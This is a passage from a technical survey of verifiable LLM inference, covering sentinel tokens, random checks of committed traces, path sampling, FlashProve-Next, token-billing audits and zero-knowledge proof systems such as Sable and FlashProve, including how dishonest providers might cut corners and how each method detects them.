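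The verifier also has to set a strict enough limit on mismatches. By default, FlashProve-Next guarantees only that fewer than half of an answer's tokens violate the sampling rule. A new proof made from a stored answer and its stored trace could therefore pass with mismatches at 24 percent of positions. Lowering the system's limits to 20 percent would catch such an answer on average, but by Song's figures it would roughly triple the work of proving. Making the new proof might already take more work than running the model again, so this replay would save work only if the provider has to prove few of its answers.

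### Sentinel tokens

Private inference lets a provider run a model on a prompt it cannot read. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, proposed using this secrecy to hide test tokens, called sentinels, among the tokens of the prompt:

1. A trusted party runs the claimed model on many random three-token sequences and publishes the resulting logits.
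2. The user picks one sequence at random and inserts its tokens at random positions in the prompt.
3. The user sets the attention mask, which controls which tokens can use information from which others, so that the sentinels attend only to each other. They therefore do not affect the answer.
4. The provider runs the model on the hidden input and returns the logits at every position.
5. The user compares the sentinels' logits with the published ones.

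A stored result will almost certainly fail, because the provider does not know which of the 50,000 possible sequences the user picked. The provider could also try to guess the sentinels' positions and run the model only there. A 14-token prompt has 680 possible sets of positions, and a 100-token prompt has about 177,000.

The protocol requires public weights and a private-inference method that the provider cannot break. Three sentinels add about 2 percent to the work for a 128-token prompt, not counting the cost of privacy. To test whether logits identify a model, Pal and colleagues added up the absolute differences between two sets of logits over all three positions. The first row of the table gives the largest difference they found, and the others give the smallest:

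| What changed | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size only | 4 | 11 |
| One step of fine-tuning | 471 | 1,090 |
| 8-bit weights | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Another model from the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

The recommended limit of 15 or 20 on the total difference is probably too strict for providers with different hardware or software. Three positions in a Llama model give 384,768 logits, so an average difference of only 0.001 per logit adds up to about 385. The log-probabilities from the two honest programs in the forum post about vLLM differed by at least 0.001. Some private-inference methods also approximate parts of the model, which could increase the difference further.

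Privacy accounts for most of the overhead. The second version of the protocol, described below, took 38 minutes to generate 100 tokens with Llama-2-7B using secure multi-party computation, in which several machines each hold a share of the data that reveals nothing by itself. zkLLM, which produces cryptographic proofs, took ten hours. Trusted hardware adds only 5 to 10 percent overhead to inference, but the user has to trust the chip to hide the sentinels.

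Multi-party computation also leaves token positions visible, although not their contents. The machines could jointly skip some positions and would pass the check if none of those contained a sentinel. They would pass 98 percent of the time if they skipped one token of a 128-token prompt, and about one time in eight if they skipped half.

The second version addresses this by adding one of 100 secret noise patterns to the prompt tokens. A small network then has to recover the pattern from the final hidden state at every position. It is about 99 percent accurate, but if errors are independent, an honest provider would fail at one or more of 128 positions about 72 percent of the time. Pal and colleagues got their best results by using the same pattern for every token in a prompt. This may let the machines cheat in another way, by skipping a token and copying in the hidden state from another position,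 which carries the same pattern.

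## Partial execution and random checks of the computation

A provider that runs the claimed model anew for every request can still save money by skipping part of the computation. The table gives an example of each shortcut. The figures for attention's share of the computation and for the saving from skipped layers come from Song's measurements on small Qwen models. The other figures are illustrative.

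| Shortcut | Example | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped layers | Running only every second layer of Qwen3-0.6B | 38% of the arithmetic |
| Fewer experts | Activating 4 experts instead of 8, where experts do 70% of the arithmetic | 35% of the arithmetic |
| Dropped context | Ignoring half of a 32,768-token conversation in Qwen3-4B | 36% of the arithmetic for each new token |
| Reduced reasoning | Writing 2,000 hidden reasoning tokens instead of 4,000 before a 500-token answer | 44% of the decoding |
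| Unverified drafts | Returning a draft model's tokens unchecked, where the draft model costs a tenth as much | Up to 90% |
| Answer cut short | Stopping after 400 tokens instead of 500 | 20% of the decoding |

Skipping layers or experts, or dropping context, changes the activations, so a verifier that recomputes them from the full prompt can detect it. Reduced reasoning is harder to detect. If the provider inserts a hidden instruction to think briefly, every activation will be correct for the prompt the model received. The verifier then needs evidence about the prompt and settings, which is why FlashProve-Next includes them in the provider's published commitment. If the provider cuts an answer short, the only wrong token may be the end marker. Random checks will usually miss a single token, so a verifier should always check the last one.

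### Cheap generation with later prefill

A provider that returns unverified drafts has no activations from the claimed model to show a verifier, but it can produce them afterwards by running the prompt and answer through the claimed model in one prefill pass. Suppose honest decoding with the claimed model takes 100 units of compute, writing the answer with a small model takes 10, and the prefill pass takes 2. The provider then uses 12 units instead of 100, a saving of 88 percent.

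The activations and log-probabilities from that pass are genuine, so TOPLOC and LOGIC will accept them.

A prefill cost of 2 percent is correct only if prefill costs one-fiftieth as much as decoding. It usually costs a third to a fifth as much, which reduces the saving to 57 to 70 percent. The provider can save more if the verifier requests evidence for only some answers, and only after receiving them. If the verifier audits one answer in 100, a prefill cost of 2 percent adds only 0.02 percent to the average cost.

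To detect this cheat, the verifier has to check whether the claimed model would have produced the returned tokens, given the preceding text, the sampling settings and the seed. If the small model produces the same token as the claimed model at 80 percent of positions, about 100 tokens in a 500-token answer will fail this check. In an honest answer of the same length, about five would fail if rounding changes 1 percent of the tokens.

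Ordinary speculative decoding also combines a small model with parallel passes through the larger claimed model, but it corrects mismatches. If the small model drafts five tokens and the claimed model would have chosen a different fourth one, an honest server keeps the first three, replaces the fourth with the claimed model's choice, discards the fifth and starts a new draft. With an 80 percent match rate, each pass yields 3.7 tokens on average, so a 500-token answer takes about 135 passes. The cheating provider keeps the mismatched tokens and makes only one pass. By Song's standard, this practice is legitimate only if there are no mismatches.

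One common form of speculative decoding would fail a seed-based check even on an honest server. It accepts or rejects each drafted token by a separate random test, which preserves the claimed model's probabilities but may produce a different token from the one the seed selects. FlashProve-Next therefore allows only a version in which the claimed model chooses each token with fixed noise and the server keeps a drafted token only if it matches that choice. This can reduce speed somewhat. In one of Song's simulations, drafts matched at 74 percent of positions under FlashProve-Next's sampling rule and at 85 percent under plain Gumbel-max sampling.

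### Opening random parts of a committed trace

Checking every activation requires a full prefill, which many customers cannot afford. In a cheaper method, the provider commits to the whole trace and then reveals random parts of it. Sending the whole trace would be impractical because, by the figures in *TensorCommitments*, Llama-2-13B produces about 35 MB of intermediate values per token, or 17 GB for a 500-token answer.

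A Merkle tree reduces all this data to one hash. The provider cuts the trace into blocks and hashes each one. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. To open the third of eight blocks, the provider sends the block and three hashes, which cover block 4, blocks 1 and 2, and blocks 5 to 8. The verifier combines them to recompute the root and compares it with the one it received earlier. Doubling the number of blocks adds only one hash to an opening, so opening one block in a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. To change a block unnoticed, the provider would have to find different data with the same hash, which is infeasible.

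The provider must send the root before it learns which operations the verifier will check, or it could compute only those. For each chosen operation, the provider opens the inputs and the output. The verifier then recomputes the operation with the claimed model's weights, which it either already holds or receives as openings of a published weight commitment.

Let f be the fraction of operations that are bad. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − f, and k independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

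1 − (1 − f)^k

If the operations in 8 of 80 equal layers are bad, the fraction of bad operations, f, is 0.1. Checking 10 randomly drawn operations then detects the cheating 65 percent of the time, and checking 44 detects it 99 percent of the time.

| Bad fraction | Draws needed for 99% detection |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

These numbers do not depend on the size of the trace, so the method suits large models. But f counts only the operations that fail their own check, and each check starts from inputs the provider supplied. A provider can therefore choose inputs that make f much smaller than the share of work it skipped.

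### Path sampling

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, first considered checking random neurons, the units that each produce one activation. They found that differences between models typically appear only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass. Their protocol, published in March 2026, instead follows a path through the whole network:

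1. A trusted party publishes a commitment to the claimed model's weights after training.
2. The provider runs the model and sends the output with a commitment to the trace.
3. The verifier sends a random number, which selects an output neuron and then one neuron in each earlier layer, back to the input.
4. For each neuron on the path, the provider opens its activation, the activations of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights on those connections.
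5. The verifier checks that aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ), where aⱼ is the neuron's activation, aᵢ are the activations that feed into it, wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a fixed function. It accepts the output if every neuron on the path passes.

The security argument depends on a condition called trace separation. If two models give sufficiently different outputs for the same input, their traces must differ by at least a set amount, except with a small probability ε₁. If the path test misses a difference of that size with probability at most ε₂, a substitute model passes with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂. Anchuri and colleagues tested both conditions experimentally because they had no proof that real networks satisfy them.

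Their first experiment used two image classifiers with the same architecture, one that distinguished dogs from cats and one that distinguished dogs from squirrels. The researchers ran both on 3,522 pictures of dogs, followed 50 random paths per picture, and measured how far the activations along each path departed from what the claimed model's weights would produce. The average departure was at least 0.070 on every path. They also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by about 5 percent. The departure rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

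These gaps are useful only if they exceed the rounding differences between honest machines. Both experiments also compared models with different training, which are easier to tell apart than a model and its own quantized copy.

Anchuri and colleagues then tried to forge traces. In the largest test, they used gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, to search for activations in Llama-2-7B-chat that would fit a desired output. They evaluated about 3.5 million paths, and the departure never fell below 0.373. In another attack, they swapped the most and least likely tokens in the model's true output and adjusted the earlier activations to fit. The smallest departure was 0.031. It is encouraging that these attacks failed, but a better one might succeed.

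The test usually misses one simple forgery. The provider runs the claimed model, changes the activation of one neuron in a layer of N neurons, and recomputes everything after it. Only the altered activation is inconsistent with its inputs, so a random path includes it with probability 1/N, or 0.024 percent in a layer of 4,096 neurons. The verifier would need about 2,800 paths for an even chance of detection and 18,900 for a 99 percent chance. The forgery saves no computation, but a malicious provider could use it to change an answer. Security against arbitrary forgeries remains an open problem for language models.

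Path sampling also checks how the model computed its output probabilities but not how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could generate the tokens with a cheaper method and then run the claimed model over them in a prefill pass. This would produce a genuine trace, so the provider would pass the check.

The protocol is much faster than zkLLM, a full cryptographic proof system. For Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model's inference and 2.4 seconds to verify it. But path sampling needs more data, 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB, and it reveals some of the weights and activations, which a closed provider would want to keep secret.

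### TensorCommitments

*TensorCommitments* changes both the commitment and the choice of what to check. In a Merkle tree with 64 branches at each node, an opening includes 63 neighbouring hashes per level. The paper's "Terkle tree" arranges each node's branches in a grid and commits to a polynomial that passes through all their values, so an opening needs only a short proof per level. On a tree with 16.8 million leaves, verification took 12 milliseconds with the Terkle tree and 17 seconds with the Merkle tree. The comparison puts Merkle trees at a disadvantage, because one with two branches per node would need only 24 hashes to open any of those leaves. The polynomial method also requires a one-time setup with secret numbers, and anyone who kept them could forge openings.

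The choice of layers is the more useful addition. The verifier can check only some layers, so it uses the weights to estimate how strongly changes to each layer would affect the output, and checks the layers that rank highest. In simulated attacks, this covered up to 75 percent more of the attacked layers than other rankings did. But a provider that knows the ranking can cheat in the unchecked layers, so the verifier sometimes selects layers at random.

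If it selects a bad layer with probability p and checks k random entries in it, a fraction ρ of which are bad, it detects the cheating with probability of at least

p × (1 − (1 − ρ)^k)

If only that layer is bad and p is 0.2, opening more entries cannot raise the chance of detection above 20 percent for one answer. Repeating the audit on 21 answers raises the chance to 99 percent.

For Llama-2-13B, the method added 0.97 percent to inference time for the provider and 0.12 percent for the verifier, which needed no GPU. Its detection accuracy was 96.02 percent, compared with 82.59 percent for TOPLOC. The gain was largest on prompts in which the attacker had swapped names or adjectives. The TOPLOC paper had reported detecting every changed prompt, so the result depends heavily on how subtle the changes are. Swapping a name saves a provider no money, so this gain is weak evidence of how well the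 method detects shortcuts.

### How FlashProve-Next works

Song's FlashProve-Next, from November 2026, applies random checks to closed models and covers the choice of tokens as well as the computation:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and to the rounding error that each kind of operation may produce.
2. It answers requests with its usual floating-point software. Added code records the inputs to every matrix multiplication and attention calculation, along with other intermediate values.
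3. After each answer, it commits to the trace with a Merkle tree.
4. A hash of that commitment, the request and the answer selects random tokens and operations, with costlier operations more likely to come up.
5. In the background, the provider produces a zero-knowledge proof that every selected item passes its check.

Full proofs such as FlashProve cover every operation, but they prove an integer version of the model that can diverge from what the server ran. FlashProve-Next checks the floating-point computation. For each selected operation, the proof starts from the inputs the server recorded, calculates a reference result, and allows only the rounding error that the committed formats can cause. For example, storing a number in BF16 can change it by at most one part in 256.

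Checking operations separately prevents these allowances from accumulating. When Song calculated a rigorous bound for a whole layer of Qwen3-0.6B, the typical allowance was more than 10⁸⁷ times the change the layer made to its input, so a check using that bound would accept almost any output.

Song found no false positives among 393,000 operations in two small models or in about 3.8 million further checks on five models. But one of PyTorch's default settings broke the rules by storing some partial sums at 16 bits. With that setting, 2,268 of 3,024 results from certain operations on prompts exceeded the allowed error, by a factor of up to 31. A provider may therefore have to adjust its software before an honest run can pass. Switching to compliant settings reduced throughput by 1 to 3 percent.

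To check a token, the proof recomputes the logits from the committed final hidden state and regenerates the random noise from a committed secret key. It accepts the token if those logits and that noise could have produced it within the allowed rounding error. Most mismatched tokens from a small model fail this test, even if the provider later used prefill to obtain a genuine trace.

Song samples the processing of the input, the computation of new tokens and the token choices separately. With a single pool, a long prompt could hide cheating during generation, because if the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the answer 500, generation accounts for only about 5 percent of the arithmetic.

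A test with skipped layers exposed a weakness in checking operations separately. Any weight multiplied by zero gives zero, so an operation with all-zero inputs passes automatically. The test provider skipped every second layer and recorded zeros for the skipped layers, which saved 38 percent of the arithmetic. The operations that failed their checks made up only 0.011 percent of the total computation, so 105 draws would have caught the provider about 1 percent of the time.

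FlashProve-Next now also counts an operation as bad if a recent step leading to it failed. Song gives two figures for the share of bad operations under this rule: 98.7 percent in a results table and 38 percent in the text. The discrepancy matters because 38 percent is below the system's default limit.

### Thresholds and excluded shortcuts

That limit is 50 percent for bad work in each computation pool and 50 percent for bad tokens. A provider can therefore skip just under half the work, or substitute just under half the tokens, without violating what the proof guarantees. Stricter limits require more checks:

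| Limit | Random checks | Proving work compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Song writes that a provider just below the default limits would still pass every time. The detection formula gives such a provider a lower chance of passing, because every sampled item has to be good. If 10 percent of one pool is bad, 105 draws miss all of it only about once in 64,000 attempts. But the provider computes the hash that selects the draws, so it can change a random number in its commitment and try again. It would soon find a selection that misses the bad items if they make up 10 percent of the pool, but would need more than 10³⁰ attempts at 49 percent.

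In another version, the provider sends its commitment first, and the client then reveals a random seed that selects the items. The provider can no longer retry, as long as the client keeps the original commitment. This version makes 51 draws from each pool, enough to detect a 10 percent share of bad items 99.5 percent of the time. Interaction with the client gives better protection against small amounts of cheating, with half as many checks.

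Song does not cover some shortcuts. In a long conversation, many earlier tokens have so little influence on attention that ignoring them changes the result by less than the allowed rounding error. At 32,768 tokens, a provider that knew exactly which tokens to ignore could skip 52 to 55 percent of the arithmetic undetected. Recording one extra number for each attention calculation reduces the share that can be skipped to 33 to 37 percent.

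In "prefix collapse", the provider processes a prompt through the first few layers and then replaces its values with zeros. Zeroing them after 6 of 80 layers removes 92 percent of the prompt's computation, but Song estimates that the system may count only about 4 percent of the work as bad. The effect on answer quality is unknown. Song excludes the attack as exotic because it makes sense only against this proof system, but a provider that has to pass this system's checks has a reason to try it.

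The guarantee also leaves out small changes to the tokens, so a provider could insert a false end marker and stop an answer early.

Even a perfect proof would show only that the provider had a valid trace for the answer. It would not show which chip computed the trace, or that it was computed while the customer was waiting. Song argues that recomputing a valid trace afterwards costs at least as much as honest inference. This is true of the number of arithmetic operations, but prefill performs them in less GPU time than decoding does. The cost argument therefore depends on the token checks.

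In a test on Qwen3-0.6B with reduced sampling, the system accepted the honest proof and rejected all 13 dishonest ones, including those that used 4-bit weights, skipped layers or shortened the context. A proof with 153 checks took 570 seconds to produce, about 103 times as long as generating the answer, and 10.8 seconds to verify. For the 4-billion-parameter version, Song tested a complete proof with only six checks. Recording the trace on that model reduced throughput by 1 to 13 percent, depending on the load. To keep the total overhead manageable, a provider would commit to every trace but produce proofs for at most about 1 percent of answers.

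### Charges for tokens never computed

A provider can also run the claimed model correctly but still inflate the bill. Suppose it generates 4,000 hidden reasoning tokens and a 500-token answer, but reports 5,000 reasoning tokens. If all output tokens cost the same, the customer overpays for them by 22 percent. Checks on the visible answer cannot detect this, because the extra tokens have no activations to check.

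*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines bills for software agents, which may call several models through a broker to complete one request. A dishonest broker can list one genuine receipt twice and leave out another. If two calls cost 5 cents and 1 cent, it can list the 5-cent receipt twice and charge 10 cents instead of 6. An auditor who checks only the signatures and the total will find nothing wrong.

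The TokenProv protocol requires the customer to sign a policy that sets a spending limit and lists the permitted models. The agent software, broker and provider then sign each call as it passes between them. The auditor matches each call the provider accepted to exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill. If a call is missing, a party that kept a signed record of it can submit that record directly.

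Signatures alone cannot show that the reported usage is true. TokenProv therefore also requires evidence, from trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof, that the token counts come from the same execution as the answer. With proofs, the provider can commit to the necessary data in its receipt and produce the proof only if an auditor asks for it. Deferring the proof reduced the protocol's processing time before the audit from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds for a request with eight calls.

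The proofs in that test covered only the accounting, such as whether the charges followed from the committed token counts. They did not show that the model had run, so they could not detect a token count that was false from the start. In separate tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts to alter bills or records with valid signatures. But it accepted all 500 cases in which the agent software and broker together hid a call, and all 500 in which the provider joined them in presenting a consistent false record. Du and colleagues guarantee only that billing is correct according to the signed records that reach the auditor.

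IMMACULATE also audits token counts on a sample of requests, but a provider could fill the hidden reasoning with 1,000 real tokens from a cheap model and still report an accurate count. Those tokens would make up 18 percent of the 5,500 generated, which is below FlashProve-Next's default limit. But if they all broke the claimed model's sampling rule, 51 draws chosen by the client would miss them only about once in 28,000 audits.

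## Cryptographic proofs of inference

A verifier that checks random operations leaves a provider some room to cheat, because it may not pick the bad ones. A full proof covers every operation. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim behind such a proof as

y = F(W, x, r)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is a sampling seed that the provider did not choose, W is the model's weights, and F is the model's computation written as equations. The verifier has x, y, r and a commitment to W, and doesn't need W itself or a GPU. A valid proof shows that weights matching the commitment produce y from x and r.

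A proof system is sound if a cheating provider has almost no chance of passing. For Sable, Solberg calculates this chance as 2⁻¹⁰³, about one in 10³¹, for each hash the provider computes while trying to cheat. Some systems are also zero-knowledge, so a provider can use them without revealing a closed model's weights.

### Fixing the weights and the arithmetic

The provider first encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. Sable treats a column of 2²³ weights (about 8.4 million) as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at twice as many points. Two different polynomials of this size differ at half or more of these points, so the verifier can detect tampering by opening a few at random. A Merkle tree hashes the values at all the points into one short value, which anyone can recompute from a published model.

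Sable's proofs gradually reveal the weights. Each proof opens 153 random groups of four points in every column, and half of a column's points are enough to reconstruct it. After about 19,000 proofs, a client could recover the whole model. FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from Anthropic, uses a commitment that hides the weights but supports only 688,127 batches of proofs, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

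The verifier must not get the commitment from the provider, which could commit to a cheaper model. The rounding rules and other constants in F must also come from another source, because a provider that supplied its own could change the computation.

Next, the system converts the model to integers, because a proof needs a computation with exactly one correct result and floating-point results depend on the order of additions. Sable stores the weights and the inputs to most matrix products as whole numbers from −127 to 127, with separate scales that are powers of two. The provider adds up the products exactly and applies the scales afterwards, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result.

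The proof uses arithmetic modulo a prime p, which in Sable is about 2.13 billion. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 60 equals 19, so a provider could report 19 instead of 120 and still satisfy the equation. Sable prevents this by keeping every value small enough not to wrap around. The longest sum in an ordinary layer has 32,768 products of at most 127 × 127 each, for a total of at most about 529 million, which is below p.

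### Checking matrix products at random points

Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication. Freivalds' check tests whether A × B = C without repeating the multiplication. Take these matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

After the provider has committed to C, the verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 3), and does three small calculations:

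1. It multiplies r by A, which gives (2×1 + 3×3, 2×2 + 3×4) = (11, 16).
2. It multiplies that result by B, which gives (11×5 + 16×7, 11×6 + 16×8) = (167, 194).
3. It multiplies r by C, which gives (2×19 + 3×43, 2×22 + 3×50) = (167, 194).

The last two results agree, so the verifier accepts. If the provider had reported 51 instead of 50, step 3 would have given (167, 197).

If the random numbers are drawn from all p possible values, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. But a provider that knew r in advance could make its errors cancel. For r = (2, 3), it could add 3 to the top-right entry of C and subtract 2 from the bottom-right one.

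Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, and the check takes 3n². For n = 4,096, the check takes about 1,400 times fewer multiplications.

Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to have all three matrices. The sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a few values at one random point. The top-left entry of C is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. Let a(X) = 1 + X, which equals 1 at X = 0 and 2 at X = 1, and let b(X) = 5 + 2X, which equals 5 and 7 at the same points. The provider then claims that a(0)b(0) + a(1)b(1) = 19.

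1. The provider sends the polynomial s(X) = a(X)b(X) = 5 + 7X + 2X².
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 5 + 14 = 19.
3. It picks a random value for X, say 10, and computes s(10) = 275.
4. The provider must now show that a(10) = 11 and b(10) = 25, which multiply to 275.

A provider that claimed the sum was 20 would have to send a different polynomial in the first step. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at at most two points, so checking at a random X would almost certainly reveal the false claim.

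For longer sums, the polynomials have several variables, and each round fixes one variable at a random value and halves the number of terms. A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. Sable chooses its random values from a set of about 2¹²⁴, so a false sum would pass all 12 rounds with probability at most 24/2¹²⁴. To check every entry of a matrix at once, the verifier first combines them using random numbers, as in Freivalds' check.

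At the end, the verifier needs one value from the weights and one from the activations. The provider proves the weight value by opening the weight commitment. The activation value becomes a claim about the output of the previous step, so the proof works backwards through the model until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier knows. In practice, the provider derives the random numbers from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, so it can complete the proof without any messages from the verifier.

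### Lookup tables for the other steps

Softmax and other non-linear steps are not sums of products. For these, the system fixes a table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. Suppose the provider used entries 3, 5 and 3 again. LogUp, the method in Sable, compares

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 3)

with 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5), the same sum written as a count of table entries, at a random value of Z. An entry missing from the table would add a fraction that nothing on the other side could match.

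Lookups also check rounding. If the provider reports that 1,000 divided by 64 rounds to 16, the proof looks up 1,000 + 32 − 64×16 = 8 in a list of the whole numbers from 0 to 63. Reporting 15 would give 72 and reporting 17 would give −56, neither of which is in the list.

Running 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, takes about 108 billion lookups. That is more than p, so a false entry a could go undetected if it appeared p times, because the copies would add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p. Sable prevents this by dividing the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, about half of p.

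### From GPT-2 to models with 31 billion parameters

Early systems were slow even on small models. According to Song, ZKML took 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual CPU cores to prove inference for an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2. zkLLM (2024) combined sumcheck with lookup tables and a special protocol for attention, and proved inference for Llama-2-13B on 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one A100 GPU. zkGPT (2025) proved inference for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core CPU, though its paper does not give the number of tokens.

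DeepProve, a 2026 system, extended proofs to every token generated for a prompt. NanoZK, from the same year, measured parts of a model separately. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that NanoZK's attention proof took 0.9 seconds with 16 activations per token and 184 seconds with 256. NanoZK measured complete layers only up to 128 activations per token, while Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. Its figure of about 68 seconds per layer for 768 activations is a projection.

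In August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding and published much faster results for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. On one H100, it reported 53 tokens per second for a sequence of 16,000 tokens and 77 tokens per second for four sequences of 4,000. The proofs were 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, and a CPU checked them in 157 to 648 milliseconds. Attestable calls these alpha results. As of 12 August, it had not named its proof system or published a soundness analysis, and outsiders could not repeat the tests. The figures may be right, but customers would have to trust Attestable that the proofs are sound.

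### What FlashProve proves

Anthropic released FlashProve with its code on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect both substitution by a routing service and tampering by an attacker. The research team, which included members from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta that uses about 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token.

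The provider commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes. It then answers requests normally and proves them afterwards in batches. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives these results for one H100:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed with 24 requests in a batch | 111 tokens per second |
| Speed with a single request | 17 tokens per second |
| Longest text in one request | 1,024 tokens |
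| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 seconds on one |

Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as serving the model, but this is still a large improvement over an earlier system. That system needed 14.3 hours to produce a proof for 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). The Chinese news report *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that the proof was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check. The earlier test ran on a single DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, so better hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

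The team also wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's soundness and zero knowledge in Lean. Their repository includes a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, which agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that the Lean work does not cover the program that produces the proofs. A bug in that program could leak information about the weights, but it could not make a correct verifier accept a false claim. Song adds that the Lean proofs of zero knowledge cover single requests but not yet batches.

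FlashProve's speed of 111 tokens per second counts all the tokens the model processes, including the prompt. According to Solberg, each proof by default checks only one output token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. A batch of 24 proofs takes about 223 seconds, so FlashProve checks one output token for every 9.3 seconds of GPU time.

A provider could exploit this default by writing the first 499 tokens of an answer with a small model, running the claimed model once to choose the 500th, and supplying a valid proof for that token. The proof takes the first 499 as given, like the prompt. Proving all 500 would take about 77 minutes of GPU time and produce 9.4 GB of proofs.

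The verifier could instead choose random positions after receiving the answer. If the small model's tokens differ from the claimed model's at 20 percent of positions, 21 proofs would detect the substitution with 99 percent probability. FlashProve can also optionally check every token of a stored answer, but its rule is looser than requiring each token to be the most likely one, and a provider could exploit that leeway.

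Sources disagree about whether FlashProve covers random sampling. Song lists it as covering selection of the most likely token or sampling with a fixed seed. Solberg, whose account is more detailed, writes that FlashProve does not check sampling and that it accepts a shortened answer as complete.

### Whole answers in Sable

Sable, which Solberg developed at the company MoonMath, proves every generated token and the reason the answer ended. Its verifier accepts an answer only if it ends at its first stop token or reaches the agreed maximum length without one. Without this rule, the verifier would also accept the beginning of any valid answer.

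The sampling seed is a hash of a client-supplied nonce, the weight commitment, the prompt and the settings. The proof shows that each token follows from the model's probabilities and the seed. It covers the entire answer in one parallel pass, like a prefill.

On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU, Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. Four such sequences took 253 seconds, while a single sequence with the same total of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds, because attention compares each token with all earlier ones in its sequence. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the 4,096-token proof cost 6.4 cents. The tests used long prompts and only 16 output tokens, but Solberg found that cost depends on total length and hardly at all on how much of it is output.

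| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | 32.8 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Output tokens checked by one proof | 1 by default | All |
| Detects an answer cut short | No | Yes |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check a proof on one CPU core | 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
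| Time compared with ordinary inference | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times (Qwen2.5-32B) |

Sable's lower figure in the last row is misleading because Solberg compared its proving time with the speed of Sable's own serving software. Sable's proofs take about 90 times as long as a faster program takes to run the model in FP8. Sable and FlashProve also take similar amounts of time per token for each parameter the model uses. But for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, Sable takes 6 to 11 times as long by that measure as FlashProve does for Llama 4 Maverick.

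Sable's advantage is therefore that one proof gives a customer evidence for a whole answer from an open model. FlashProve needs many proofs to cover an answer as strictly. A closed provider, however, cannot use Sable without giving its weights away.

### The gap between the integer model and the served model

Both systems prove an integer version of the model, while most services run floating-point versions. Solberg measured how much this changes Qwen2.5-32B by comparing Sable's version and two common 8-bit formats with the original 16-bit model:

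| Version | Increase in perplexity | Same most likely token as the original | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | none | all positions | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| FP8 | 0.7% | 95.5% of positions | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integers (SmoothQuant) | 1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer version | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

Sable's integer version loses 1.4 points on MMLU and 0.6 on GSM8K, which many customers might accept, but the changes in individual tokens matter more for the proof. If matches at different positions were independent, the 16-bit model and the integer version would agree on a whole 20-token answer only about 5 percent of the time. An honest provider therefore cannot answer with the 16-bit model and then prove the result with Sable. It has to serve the integer version from the start and tell customers so. A provider that sold the integer version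 as the 16-bit model would be committing quantization fraud, even though its proof would be valid.

The integer version is also slower to serve. With 4,096 input tokens and 16 output tokens, Sable's software took 1.86 seconds and the FP8 program took about 1.1.

Solberg traced about a third of the increase in perplexity to the 8-bit queries and keys used in attention. Storing them in 12 bits removed 37 percent of the increase, but the resulting numbers would no longer fit the lookup table for softmax. For two Qwen3 models, a different choice of scales removed 23 and 53 percent of the increase without adding computation to the proofs.

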